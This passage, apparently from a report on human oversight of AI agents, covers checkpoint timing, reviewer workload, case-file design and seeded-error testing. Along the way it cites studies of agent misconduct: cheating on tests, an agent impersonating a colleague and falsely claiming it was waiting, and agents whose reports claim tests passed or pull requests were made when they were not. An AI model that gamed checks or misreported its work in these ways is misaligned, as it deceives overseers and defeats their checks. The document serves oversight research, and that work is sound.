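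Requiring the programming agents to escalate any safety concern to the manager did not reliably close the gap, probably because an agent that runs only its own part of the software has no concern to escalate. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, one agent responsible for testing the whole system and free to change any part of it. A sensible extension would be to have the safety lead take unresolved conflicts, such as the choice between cost and missed cases, to a person. The study did not test this, and it used only Claude models.

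A reporting channel is more useful to agents that have already run into the problem. A tool for reporting broken tests, combined with a written ban on cheating, cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% across eight models (Gomez, 2026, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*).

### Errors the agent has not noticed

An agent cannot ask about an error it has not noticed. Suppose the agents in the running case had doubts about 10 of their 40 harmful actions, asked about all 10, and always got the right answer. The other 30 would still go ahead. With a lower threshold for asking, the agents would ask about more of the actions they are slightly unsure about, but none of those they are confidently wrong about.

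A lack of questions is therefore weak evidence that a run went well. In the original HiL-Bench results, GPT-5.3 Codex asked the fewest questions of the four main models and also solved the fewest tasks, so a reviewer who saw only the models' questions would have had the least to review from the model that failed most often.

The screen should not rate an action as safer because the agent is confident, since an agent that has misunderstood a task will be confident for the wrong reasons. Agents' questions also compete with these independent checks for the reviewer's time. If agents asked 50 three-minute questions a day, the reviewer in the running case would have time for only 80 of the 130 cases from the stricter screen. If the other 50 were dropped at random, the reviewer would catch about 15 harmful actions from the screen instead of 24, so the questions would have to prevent at least nine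 others to make up the difference. An organisation can reserve part of the reviewer's day for independent checks, including checks of some runs in which the agent asked nothing.

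## Timing reviews in long and parallel runs

An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask for help, so a reviewer has to check its run without being asked. Checking every few minutes would use up the reviewer's day, while checking only at the end could waste hours of the agent's work. The best interval depends mainly on how long each check takes and how often errors occur.

### How errors build up

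In the running case, each action has a 0.4% chance of being harmful. If those chances were independent, a run of 40 actions would have an 85% chance of containing no harmful action, and a run of 500 would have a 13% chance. But an agent builds on its earlier actions. If it misreads something early in the run, every later step may follow correctly from that misreading, and a reviewer who examines one of those steps would find nothing wrong.

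*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checked during those turns would have seen an agent apparently waiting for a slow colleague.

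Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the final failure was about two thirds of the run's length.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. A reviewer who finds an agent stuck in a loop should therefore look for the belief that started it, because telling the agent to try again may only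 restart the loop.

Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

This evidence about long runs is only suggestive. Nobody has checked how well the model's labels agree with a person's on the same questions, although in 59% of the runs that had both, the model's starting point was within one step of the step human labellers considered decisive. Most of the runs were short, with a median of nine steps in the largest group. All the runs failed, which favours early mistakes because they have more time to ruin a run. The method also favours early mistakes by design. If three mistakes fell at random points in a run, the first would come within the first 21% of the run half the time. Still, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that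 also found early errors whose symptoms appeared much later.

On this evidence, an early review takes little enough of the reviewer's attention to be worthwhile. It should cover the instructions that agents give each other as well as the plan, since in one system a fifth of the failures began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

### Deriving a checkpoint interval

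A checkpoint is a planned point at which a reviewer examines the run so far. Suppose each review takes C minutes, and the agent makes a serious error, meaning one that spoils the work after it, once every M minutes on average. These errors are not the same as the 40 harmful actions in the running case. If the reviewer checks every T minutes, an error is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so the agent wastes T/2 minutes on average before the next check reveals it.

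For each minute that the agent works, reviews cost C/T minutes and errors waste T/2 minutes once every M minutes:

cost per minute = C / T + T / (2M)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

T = √(2CM)

If a review takes nine minutes and errors occur every 200 minutes, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 9 × 200), or 60 minutes. The table shows the time lost for each hour of agent work.

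| Time between checks | Reviewing | Wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 18 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

Checking twice as often as the best interval, or half as often, raises the total by only 25%. An organisation that doesn't know its agents' error rate to within a factor of two can therefore choose a reasonable interval. It can also lengthen the interval when reviewers are short of time. One reviewer with 390 minutes a day could do 43 nine-minute reviews, or about one for every 83 minutes of agent work if the agents work 60 hours in total. At that interval, the total rises only from 18 minutes to 19 for each hour of work.

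Computer engineers use the same formula, which John Young published in 1974, to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. A crash loses the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's mistake wastes the work that follows it, up to the next review.

### What changes the interval

The formula assumes that a review catches every error and that a minute of the reviewer's time is worth as much as a minute of the agent's. Neither is likely to be true. The table shows how the best interval changes when one condition differs from the example.

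| Change to the example | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes |
| Each review catches 80% of errors | 49 minutes |
| Each review catches 50% of errors | 35 minutes |
| A reviewer's minute costs as much as four agent minutes | 120 minutes |
| Each minute of bad work takes four minutes to put right | 30 minutes |

When a review misses an error, the agent wastes at least one more full interval. If each review catches an error with probability h, the best interval becomes √(2CM × h / (2 − h)), which is shorter than it would be with perfect reviews because the next check gives another chance to catch the error. This assumes that each review is independent of the last. A reviewer who missed an error because they don't understand databases will probably miss it again an hour later, so more frequent checks by the same person would mostly waste time.

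A higher cost per reviewer minute, by contrast, lengthens the best interval. Reviewers are scarce and agents are fairly cheap, so assuming that a reviewer's minute costs four times as much as an agent's could be too low for routine work. But an agent working on live data may create damage that takes far longer to repair than it took to cause. If the cost ratio and the ratio of repair time to the time spent causing the damage are both four, they cancel out and the best interval is again 60 minutes.

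Only the fixed part of the nine minutes belongs in C. A review after two hours usually takes longer than one after 30 minutes because there is more to read. But if reading time grows in proportion to the work, it takes up the same share of each hour whatever the interval, so it doesn't affect the best choice. If the reviewer needs three minutes to remember what the run is for, and another minute for every ten minutes of agent work, the best interval is √(2 × 3 × 200), or 35 minutes. Anything that helps a returning reviewer remember the run faster shortens the best interval.

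Errors may also be more common at the start. If they arrive every 50 minutes in the first hour and every 400 minutes after that, the formula gives a check every 30 minutes at first and every 85 minutes later. No interval protects against harm done in a single step, so steps that could cause such harm need a block or an approval prompt.

### Fixed, triggered and random checks

Checks at fixed times are easy to plan and limit how long an error can go unexamined, but most find nothing new. If errors occur on average once every 200 minutes, the chance of a new error between hourly checks is only about 26%.

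An event-triggered check happens when something in the run suggests trouble, such as the agent repeating a failed step, overrunning its expected time, changing its plan, editing files outside the task or pausing to ask a question. In the example, an error wastes 30 minutes on average before an hourly check, so a trigger that catches it immediately saves that time. A nine-minute review is therefore worthwhile if at least 30% of the trigger's alarms are real.

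Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached the errors in their 95 failed runs. A rule for detecting stalled runs would have reached 40% of them, and a written statement of the task's scope, fixed at the start, would have reached 67%. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have reached 74%. These figures are judgements; nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

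Good triggers reduce the need for scheduled checks, but less than proportionally, because the best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time between errors. If triggers catch half of all errors immediately, the rest arrive every 400 minutes and the best interval rises from 60 minutes to 85. If they catch nine errors in ten, it rises to 190 minutes, so a tenth as many errors still require about a third as many checks.

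Random checks are poor at catching errors. Suppose a run has 500 actions, five of them bad, and the reviewer examines 50 chosen at random. The chance of missing all five is:

(450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) = 59%

The sample therefore includes at least one bad action 41% of the time. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the bad actions they see, they catch at least one 34% of the time. To have a 90% chance of including a bad action, the sample would need 184 actions, more than a third of the run.

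Some random checks are still necessary because triggers respond only to problems that somebody anticipated. If no trigger fires all week, a reviewer who looks only at triggered cases can't tell whether the agents worked well or went wrong in a new way. A random sample of the other actions shows how much the triggers miss, although it takes hundreds of clean checks to show that the error rate is below 1%. Each error found this way can also suggest a new trigger.

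A scattered sample is more likely than a continuous block to catch bad actions that occur together. Suppose the five bad actions came one after another in the middle of the run. Fifty scattered actions would still include at least one of them 41% of the time, but a randomly placed block of 50 consecutive actions would do so only about 12% of the time. Scattered actions are hard to judge without their surroundings, so a sensible compromise is to pick many random points and read a few actions around each.

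Random timing can also waste more of the agent's time. If checks came at completely random times, an hour apart on average, the agent would waste an average of 60 minutes per error, compared with 30 for checks exactly every hour, because more errors would fall in the very long gaps. Choosing one random moment within each hour reduces the average to 35 minutes, and the reviewer still sees parts of the work that a strict timetable might always miss, such as a job that the agent starts just after each hourly report.

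### How many runs one person can supervise

Research on robots provides a simple estimate of how many machines one person can manage. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich call this number fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and how long the person must spend on it before leaving it again:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

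Dividing the time a robot works alone by the time it needs from a person gives the number of other robots that person can attend to in the meantime, and the added one counts the first robot. An agent that runs for 60 minutes between nine-minute reviews has a fan-out of 60 / 9 + 1, or about 7.7, so a reviewer could supervise seven such agents.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each agent needs attention just when the reviewer is free. If the times between reviews and the lengths of reviews vary randomly, as in a simple queue, the average wait for a review to begin is about 13 minutes with seven agents and about seven minutes with five. The estimate also leaves the reviewer no time for other work, including cases that a screen escalates.

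A more serious problem is deciding what counts as acceptable unattended work. It is usually easy to see when a robot has drifted off course, but an agent working from a false assumption produces normal-looking files. If someone measured unattended time as the time until the agent stops or asks a question, and that was three hours, the formula would give a fan-out of 21. One person could keep 21 such agents busy, but would check each one far less often than every 60 minutes, the interval that the error rate justifies.

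The psychologist John Senders studied how often people should look at each of several instruments. His 1964 work used a result from communications engineering: an observer can follow a changing signal by sampling it at twice its highest frequency. A dial whose fastest swings take ten seconds therefore needs a look about every five seconds. People in his experiments looked more often at faster dials, but they looked at slow dials more often than the theory required and at fast dials less often.

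This supports checking agent runs more often if they can go wrong quickly. But the frequency of checks should vary less than Senders' rule implies, because reviewing a run takes minutes, while reading a dial takes a moment. If one agent makes an error every 50 minutes and another every 800, the interval formula sets checks every 30 minutes for the first and every 120 for the second. The first agent gets only four times as many checks, although it makes errors 16 times as often.

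Switching between runs also takes time. If a reviewer spends three of the nine minutes remembering what the agent was doing, not needing those three minutes would raise the fan-out from 7.7 to 11. A programmer who reviews agents between other tasks must then find their place in their own work. If that takes another six minutes, each review takes 15 minutes in total, and the best interval rises from 60 minutes to 77.

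### Developers with several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at a research organisation within Microsoft. Most ran two to four agents at once, most commonly three. One had used a cloud service to give small, separate problems to 20 agents. Users usually started another agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first.

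All 14 participants described extra work coordinating and monitoring the agents. One could no longer remember or find what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Participants looked for four signs that an agent needed them: it had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but participants missed these two signs most often. They would return to a window and find that the agent had been stuck for some time.

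Eleven of the 14 reduced the need for supervision by dividing tasks so that agents would not alter each other's output. One found that reconciling agents' changes to overlapping code took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Separation also limits how far a mistake can spread. Jarmak notes that a fault in a chain of agents contaminates everything downstream, while shared systems that record where information came from can keep the fault local. The risk of faults spreading down a chain is a good reason to review work just before one agent passes it to the next.

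Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with these problems. It plans which tasks can run together, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents, used it for one project and worked without it on another. Each project had six small programming tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
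|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed | 4.2 of 6 | 5.7 of 6 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents people would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%, but participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review any code, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer errors. People who feel comfortable running four agents instead of 2.6 will have less time to review each one, and could take on more than they can check. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the dashboard from that of the planning tool, which warned people when two tasks would change the same file.

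### Teams too large to follow

Some teams have too many agents for a person to review each agent even briefly. In September 2026, one researcher and dozens of agents at Anthropic completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the agents as working largely autonomously for 11 days. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, the researcher occasionally told the agents which direction or theorem to prioritise, and left most of the definitions, intermediate proofs and division of work to them.

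Two months later, Anthropic repeated the proof with a larger team and no researcher steering it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. If all 1,000 agents were active throughout, they did 28,700 hours of work. At nine minutes of review per hour of work, the reviewer in the running case would have needed more than 660 working days.

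Automated controls replaced human checkpoints. Each agent worked in an isolated sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. A grader checked each finished proof. Lean would reject any invalid deduction, so other agents could not unknowingly build on it.

People could also check the September proof without reading its more than 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the proof and ran a separate checking program on it, and that it passed. A person still needs to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement, since a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. Anthropic used the same kind of program to confirm that its theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library.

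Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, which is a demanding test, though code that passes it can still have silent defects. Few other tasks have a check this strict. A market analysis or a hiring policy has no comparable test, so a team of agents working on one could build on a bad assumption for days.

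Even with a proof checker, early attempts in the Fermat project failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They recovered after moving to a platform with a shared graph of what they had proved and what remained. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that quirks which are harmless in one agent might compound across a group. A reviewer who sampled agents one at a time could find each one acceptable and miss both kinds of problem. Some checks on a large team should therefore examine what the agents share, such as the task list, the notes they leave for each other and the combined result.

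## What to show the reviewer

How many harmful actions a reviewer catches depends partly on what they are shown. In the running example, a reviewer with an 80% hit rate catches 24 of the 30 harmful actions that the stricter screen sends them. A confusing display that lowered the hit rate to 50% would reduce this to 15, and a better one that raised it to 90% would increase it to 27, with the same 390 minutes of work.

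*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared several displays for an agent that browses the web. In one study, 12 employees of a technology company judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They did not reject more correct answers with the list, which suggests a higher d′ rather than a lower criterion. But the tasks differed between formats, and the gap between the list and the flowchart was only six judgements out of 23. The list also took longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with five for the linked text, so participants caught more errors per minute with the linked text.

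The researchers then combined the list with the agent's full record and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% with the ordinary display to 77% with the new one. Judging by the reported averages, participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. With the new display, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

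Green ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a tick beside it. A tick is useful only if it is based on something other than the agent's own account.

### What a case file should hold

A case file is everything the reviewer sees about one action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An ordinary log leaves much of this out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public sources on agents, points out that a record of an agent's call to another service does not show who authorised the call or whether anyone independently checked the result.

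The file shown to the reviewer should include the exact action, what the person asked for, what will change, whether it can be undone, what evidence supports it, and what nobody has checked.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up my old branches", and the agent proposes to delete 14 remote branches. A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and a remote branch is the copy on the team's shared server.

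A poor file would contain the agent's explanation, "Removing stale, merged branches as requested", and a command that reads the branch names from a temporary file. The reviewer could not see which branches would disappear, and would have only the agent's word that they were merged, meaning that the main version already included their contents. A good file for the same action might look like this:

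| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete 14 branches from the shared server, listed by name, owner and date of last change |
| Request | "Clean up my old branches" |
| What will change | Eleven branches are already in the main version. Three hold 27 changes that are not, and two of those three belong to a colleague |
| Undo | Possible for now. A saved list of each branch's last change lets someone recreate it until the server purges the data |
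| Evidence | A script outside the agent compared all 14 branches with the main version |
| Not checked | Whether automated jobs use the branches, and whether anyone still needs the three unmerged ones |

With this file, the reviewer can see within a minute that the developer said "my" branches and that two belong to someone else. If the display offers an option besides approving or refusing everything, the reviewer can allow eleven deletions and ask about the other three. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked for such an option.

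The evidence should come from a check that could show the action is wrong. A second search for old branches would only return the same 14, but comparing them with the main version would show that three are unmerged. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects because they ran checks that, like the second search, could not reveal them.

The list of what nobody has checked is the easiest part to leave out, because an agent's record covers only what it did. In one task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

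### The agent's summary, the raw record and an independent check

Summaries save a great deal of time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed coding sessions in which the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report. A reviewer who spent three minutes on the raw record would have about three seconds per action. Summaries also supply context. When participants in the browsing study saw only requirements and assumptions, some felt lost and went back to the agent's full record to understand what it had been doing.

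But a summary leaves out most of the work. Across 5,115 sessions, the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions on average. Some omission is inevitable, and the study does not show how many of the missing actions mattered. An incomplete report is also a weak warning sign, since reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

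Reports can also mislead through what they include. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its log contained no command to do so. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work they had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. In the branch example, the claim "merged" would have carried a mark until the script ran.

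Even an accurate summary can pull the reviewer's judgement towards the agent's. This pull can be strong, as it was for the data analysts who mostly chose whichever option their agent argued for. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to limit it in fact-checking, comparing ten forms of AI help with statements that the AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

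When the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3% if people worked unaided and 91.3% if they saw the evidence. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, so an organisation would have to retest a display after its reviewers had used it for a while.

Besides being long, raw records can be wrong. One participant in the browsing study read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held only two. A file should therefore show the actual state of the basket, database or server where possible.

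An independent check can find the parts of a long record that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitors had to identify that decision and point to the evidence. Grouping the record into requests, actions and responses improved most models' results, but the best score for identifying the decision was still only about 0.52 out of 1. Reviewers should therefore not treat a monitor's failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one.

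An AI checker can also accept claims too easily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether agents' logs supported 99 claims the agents had made. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. The sample was not representative, so neither figure estimates how often agents' claims are false, but a checker that accepts claims this easily would reassure the reviewer without scrutinizing much. A script that compares branches doesn't have this problem, though it can check only what it was written to check.

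### An audit assistant for a research paper

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps people find errors in an agent's work. The DiscoveryAgent system carries out long research projects and records each step. The researchers planted 36 errors in a paper based on one of its projects, which was about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Each error misrepresented the code or records. The researchers had already excluded the most obvious errors and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time available.

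Eight reviewers each had an hour. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records and an audit assistant, which could search everything and answer questions but not change anything.

| | Paper and code | With records and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Average planted errors found, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
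| Problems reported in total | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Reports that matched none | 20 | 19 |

Reviewers with the assistant found 14 times as many planted errors as reviewers without it, but the group without it found only one. Three more catches in that group would have reduced the ratio to 3.5. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. Even with the assistant, the average reviewer missed about 90% of the planted errors.

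The study gives no false-alarm rate, because nobody judged whether the reports that matched no planted error were mistaken or described real faults in the AI-written paper. Both groups made almost the same number of unmatched reports, so there is no sign that the assistant helped only by making people report more.

The comparison also changed two things at once by giving the assisted group both extra records and an AI to search them. A separate test without human reviewers suggests that the records mattered a great deal. An AI auditor looking for 25 false claims among 50 had an F1 score (calculated in the same way as Ask-F1) of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. The organisation of the records mattered too. When another system's report left out a warning about reused test data, all three auditors that could have caught this missed it because the evidence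 was scattered across separate experiments. A case file that gathers the evidence in one place should therefore help people.

An assistant can make mistakes of its own. In one session, it flagged a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. A reviewer who knew less about the subject might have reported the supposed error.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

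Another way to limit anchoring is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's answer, which is one kind of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

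| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped, but people still did far worse than if they had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, probably because people also rejected good advice. For an agent reviewer, forcing would be worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, but not if the two are equally bad.

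Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on every case would cut the reviewer's capacity in the running example from 130 cases a day to 111. If they worked from the top of the looser screen's ranked list, stopping earlier would mean reaching only about one fewer harmful action, so the wait would make up for that loss if it raised their hit rate from 80% to about 83%. Answering first doesn't have to take much longer than an ordinary review, because the reviewer can spend the time reading the request and the proposed change.

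Losing reviewers' goodwill may be harder to avoid. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. Reviewers who resent the extra step may start entering the same first answer every time.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first also did not help the physicians in the experiment on diagnostic malfunctions. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of how people make decisions with language models, reports that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

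Asking the reviewer a question about the agent's plan may work better than imposing a delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Asking people to name an assumption behind a step reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful, and asking both questions did not help further. Participants had already seen the plan and draft, so the study did not test whether reviewers should form their own judgment first.

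None of these experiments had people judge an agent's action before reading its explanation. Studies of agents do show that people miss errors in detailed records, that agents' reports omit most of their actions, and that an agent's arguments sway people's choices. The evidence for hiding the AI's verdict comes from fact-checking, and the evidence for having reviewers answer first comes mainly from experiments that used pictures of meals.

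For its few most serious actions, where the extra time matters least, an organisation could try having the reviewer read the request, the exact action and the measured changes, then record a decision before opening the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record for later analysis. If reviewers often switch from refusing to approving after reading the explanation, someone can check whether those actions turned out to be harmless.

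## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The running case assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they examine. An organisation cannot find this figure in its ordinary records, because a missed error looks the same as a correct approval. The most direct way to measure it is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports do this every day, and Anthropic did it once with 1,053 hired testers.

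### Fake threats in real luggage

Few passengers carry bombs, so an airport could wait years to learn whether a screener would notice one. Threat image projection avoids the wait by superimposing a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who presses the alarm button learns immediately whether the threat was fake. The idea is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales note in *One Year Later* that Donald Broadbent discussed its basic principle in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

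According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the fake images to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. These aims partly conflict, because making screeners more alert changes the performance being measured.

Researchers have used the records to study attention at work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was 2%, but the decline then accelerated. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

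Judging individual screeners is harder. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find. It also recommends allowing for image difficulty. A knife is harder to recognise from an unusual angle or underneath other objects, so a screener with a low score may have had harder images.

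Fake cases may be more useful for measuring how well reviewers detect errors than for improving their detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* simulated breast screening and found that adding cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Planting errors in agents' work

An organisation could adapt the airports' method to AI agents as follows.

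1. Choose faults from real incidents and near misses, such as an overly broad access role or the deletion of a colleague's branches, and change the names and dates. Ask outside testers to invent others, because incident records contain only the harm that somebody noticed.
2. Make the faults harmless. The review software should display the planted action without connecting the "approve" button to any live system. If the planted action temporarily replaces a real one, the real one must return to the queue afterwards, or the test will let it through unreviewed.
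3. Spread the faults at random over the working day, and include easy, moderate and hard ones. People who will not take the test can rate the difficulty in advance.
4. Tell reviewers that tests occur, but not when. Give one colleague the list of planted faults, so that nobody shuts down a live system because of a fake.
5. Record the reviewer's decisions on harmless cases too. A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault.
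6. Check that a refusal would have stopped the action in time. Sterz and colleagues give malfunctioning stop buttons as an example of control that a person only seems to have.

The result includes false alarms because they also do damage. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a screener's alarm leads to a second search, typically by hand and with an explosives test. A false alarm from someone reviewing an agent's work may delay a colleague or make the agent abandon a good solution. Gaube and colleagues describe three standards of effective oversight, and the most demanding requires people to reduce the risks of their own interventions as well as those of the AI system.

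In the running case, reviewing three seeded errors a day would take nine minutes, or 2.3% of the reviewer's time. Telling the reviewer after each decision whether they caught the error would also give them feedback on misses, which they seldom get from real work.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

After ten working days, the reviewer has seen 30 seeded errors and caught 24. The measured hit rate is 80%, but a small sample leaves a good deal of doubt. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with the result:

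interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The reviewer could therefore be catching from 19 to 27 of the 30 real harmful actions that the stricter screen sends each day.

Even a reviewer who catches all 60 seeded errors could be missing nearly one in 20 errors overall. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is still 5% when m is 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives a quick approximation of the miss rate at which a perfect score still has a 5% chance.

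Detecting a change takes more data, because both the earlier and the later rate are uncertain:

seeded errors in each period = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates before and after are p₁ and p₂. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of reporting one when nothing has changed. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 79.

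| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Seeded errors in each period | Working days per period, at three a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 291 | 97 |
| 60% | 79 | 27 |
| 50% | 36 | 12 |

A single reviewer could therefore perform considerably worse for more than a month before the test reliably showed it. If the organisation has tested for long enough to be confident that the old rate was 80%, about 40 new seeded errors are enough to detect a fall to 60%. Five reviewers who each get three seeded errors a day would together provide 79 results in just over a week. But a team average can hide one weak reviewer, since four people with a hit rate of 85% and one with 60% average 80%.

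Managers should be especially careful with small tests of individual reviewers. If a test contains ten seeded errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors over the long run has a one-in-six chance of catching at least eight, and a reviewer who catches 80% has a one-in-eight chance of catching six or fewer. A manager who compared their scores could retrain the wrong person.

These calculations also assume that the faults are equally difficult in both periods, but the difficulty of the planted defects in *Looks Fine to Me* varied widely. Replacing an easy fault with a hard one would look like a collapse in performance even if the reviewers had not changed. Showing one fault 79 times doesn't solve this, because reviewers would learn to recognise it.

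The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, since the reviewer sees about 100 harmless cases every day. Someone has to confirm that the refused cases were harmless, but they can check a sample. With both rates, the organisation can tell whether a fall in the hit rate comes from a stricter criterion or a lower d′, and choose the remedy to match.

### Why a good score can mislead

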